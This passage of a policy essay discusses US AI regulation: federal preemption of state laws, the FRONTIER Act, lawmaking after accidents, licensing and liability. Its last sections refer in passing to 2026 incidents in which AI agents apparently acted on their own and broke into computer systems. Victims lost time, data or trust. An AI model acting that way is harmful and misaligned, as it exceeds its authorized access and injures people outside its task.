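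### Should federal law override the states?

Companies would prefer a single national rule, and the Trump administration has tried to move toward one without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

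None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override state law by announcement. Pressure may still lead states to change their laws. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

Supporters of having Congress override state AI laws argue for uniform rules, though they also have stronger arguments. Rep. Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it in a statement on Capitol Releases for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". One frontier developer has proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then displace them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

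Bullock makes the more substantial argument, that the federal government is better equipped than the states to regulate AI. Serious threats from AI would be a matter of national security, and the federal government has far more expertise and money than any state. It can also write detailed regulations, whereas Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to set rules for them. Bullock therefore expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Federal expertise takes years to build, which is a reason to start building it before an emergency.

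Yet Bullock opposed the June draft as written. For three years it would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He expected courts to apply those words to a law's effects as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. The draft might also have blocked some child safety laws. He was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks became clearer.

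Incident-based regulation depends on legislatures learning from incidents and then passing laws, and so far the states have done most of the legislating. A three-year block on state AI laws would stop the legislatures most likely to act on what incident reports revealed.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed the override to risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock called reasonable. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the override and the lack of whistleblower protections.

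Another supporter, in a statement on Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements are ready. This change would be easy and important. The federal rule on reporting cyberattacks was still unfinished more than four years after Congress ordered it, and a similar delay after state laws were displaced would leave developers with no duty in force.

In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. Someone would have to decide which law is stricter, and that can be unclear. For example, a state might require a report within 24 hours of an injury, while federal law requires one within 72 hours of any loss of control. The state law would then have a stricter deadline but a weaker definition of an incident. A floor would also give up most of the uniformity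 that companies want from a federal law.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members to want heavier regulation but notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who favors light regulation. A reporting duty is perhaps the most likely measure to pass, since it would burden companies the least.

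### Laws written after accidents

Regulating by incident relies on governments to learn from accidents and respond sensibly, which they sometimes do. Drug regulation is the usual example. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The company hadn't tested the medicine for safety and had no legal duty to do so. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A reform bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, so the disaster mainly won votes for reform that had already been proposed.

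The next big reform was less suited to the disaster that prompted it. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, where regulators had held up its approval. In 1962 Congress responded with a law whose best-known provision requires companies to prove that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it wasn't safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had more than halved the flow of new drugs, and that patients lost more from this than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. The argument has never quite ended, partly because it is harder to identify people harmed by the lack of a drug than people harmed by a bad one.

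More recent transport accidents show that the response can be uneven. In January 2025 a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its report on February 17, 2026, and within days House leaders released a bill. It addressed all 50 of the board's recommendations, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026). The chair of the House transportation committee had called a rival Senate bill "emotional legislation", according to Marquette, Ogozalek and Pawlyk's *House committee leaders release air safety bill as alternative to ‘ROTOR Act’* (2026). The NTSB later supported a revised House bill, but most of the victims' families still wanted tougher requirements, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Revised House aviation safety bill wins NTSB support* (2026).

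A detailed independent investigation is a good protection against overreaction, because legislators can debate specific recommendations instead of reacting in anger. But it doesn't guarantee that they will act. Three years after a train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, senators were reintroducing a rail safety bill that draws on NTSB recommendations (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*, 2026).

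The response to AI has been similarly mixed. California's governor ordered a review within two months of the first disclosures. Congress looked unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. The nearest federal precedent, a board that reviewed major cyberattacks, had no statutory basis, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation.

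Legislators in a hurry tend to pass whatever bill is already written. After a serious AI accident, they might pass the FRONTIER Act, California's November plan or something much cruder. People who think regulation should wait for evidence therefore have a reason to help draft it now.

### Licensing and liability

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before releasing a model, much as a drug company does before selling a drug. Licensing appeals most to people who worry about irreversible harm, because a regulator can refuse permission before anyone is hurt. According to Bullock, officials in the Trump administration have considered mandatory licensing. Bullock also describes the June order on Fable 5 as licensing in practice. The order had no published criteria and gave the company no due process, which is roughly what to expect when a government has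 no law to use and must improvise.

A permanent scheme would need a test for whether a model is safe enough. Drug regulators have clinical trials, but AI has no test as well established. A license to release a model would also have come too late for most of the incidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing. To prevent those incidents, the government would have to license the experiments themselves, which would be far more intrusive and could delay the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous.

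Liability appeals to people who doubt that regulators can keep up with AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill, says that tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology. A duty of reasonable care applies to new systems without lawmakers having to rewrite it.

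The incidents of 2026 fit this model badly. Most victims lost time, data or trust, and courts may award little for those losses. Existing computer crime law is also hard to apply, because the main federal statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta conclude that there is no clear culprit when an agent acts by itself. Legislatures could make developers legally responsible for their agents' break-ins whether or not anyone intended them.

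A victim would still have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker it couldn't name, and RubyGems waited four months for outside researchers to identify a likely attacker. Unless developers have to notify the people harmed by their agents, many of those people will never learn that they have a claim.
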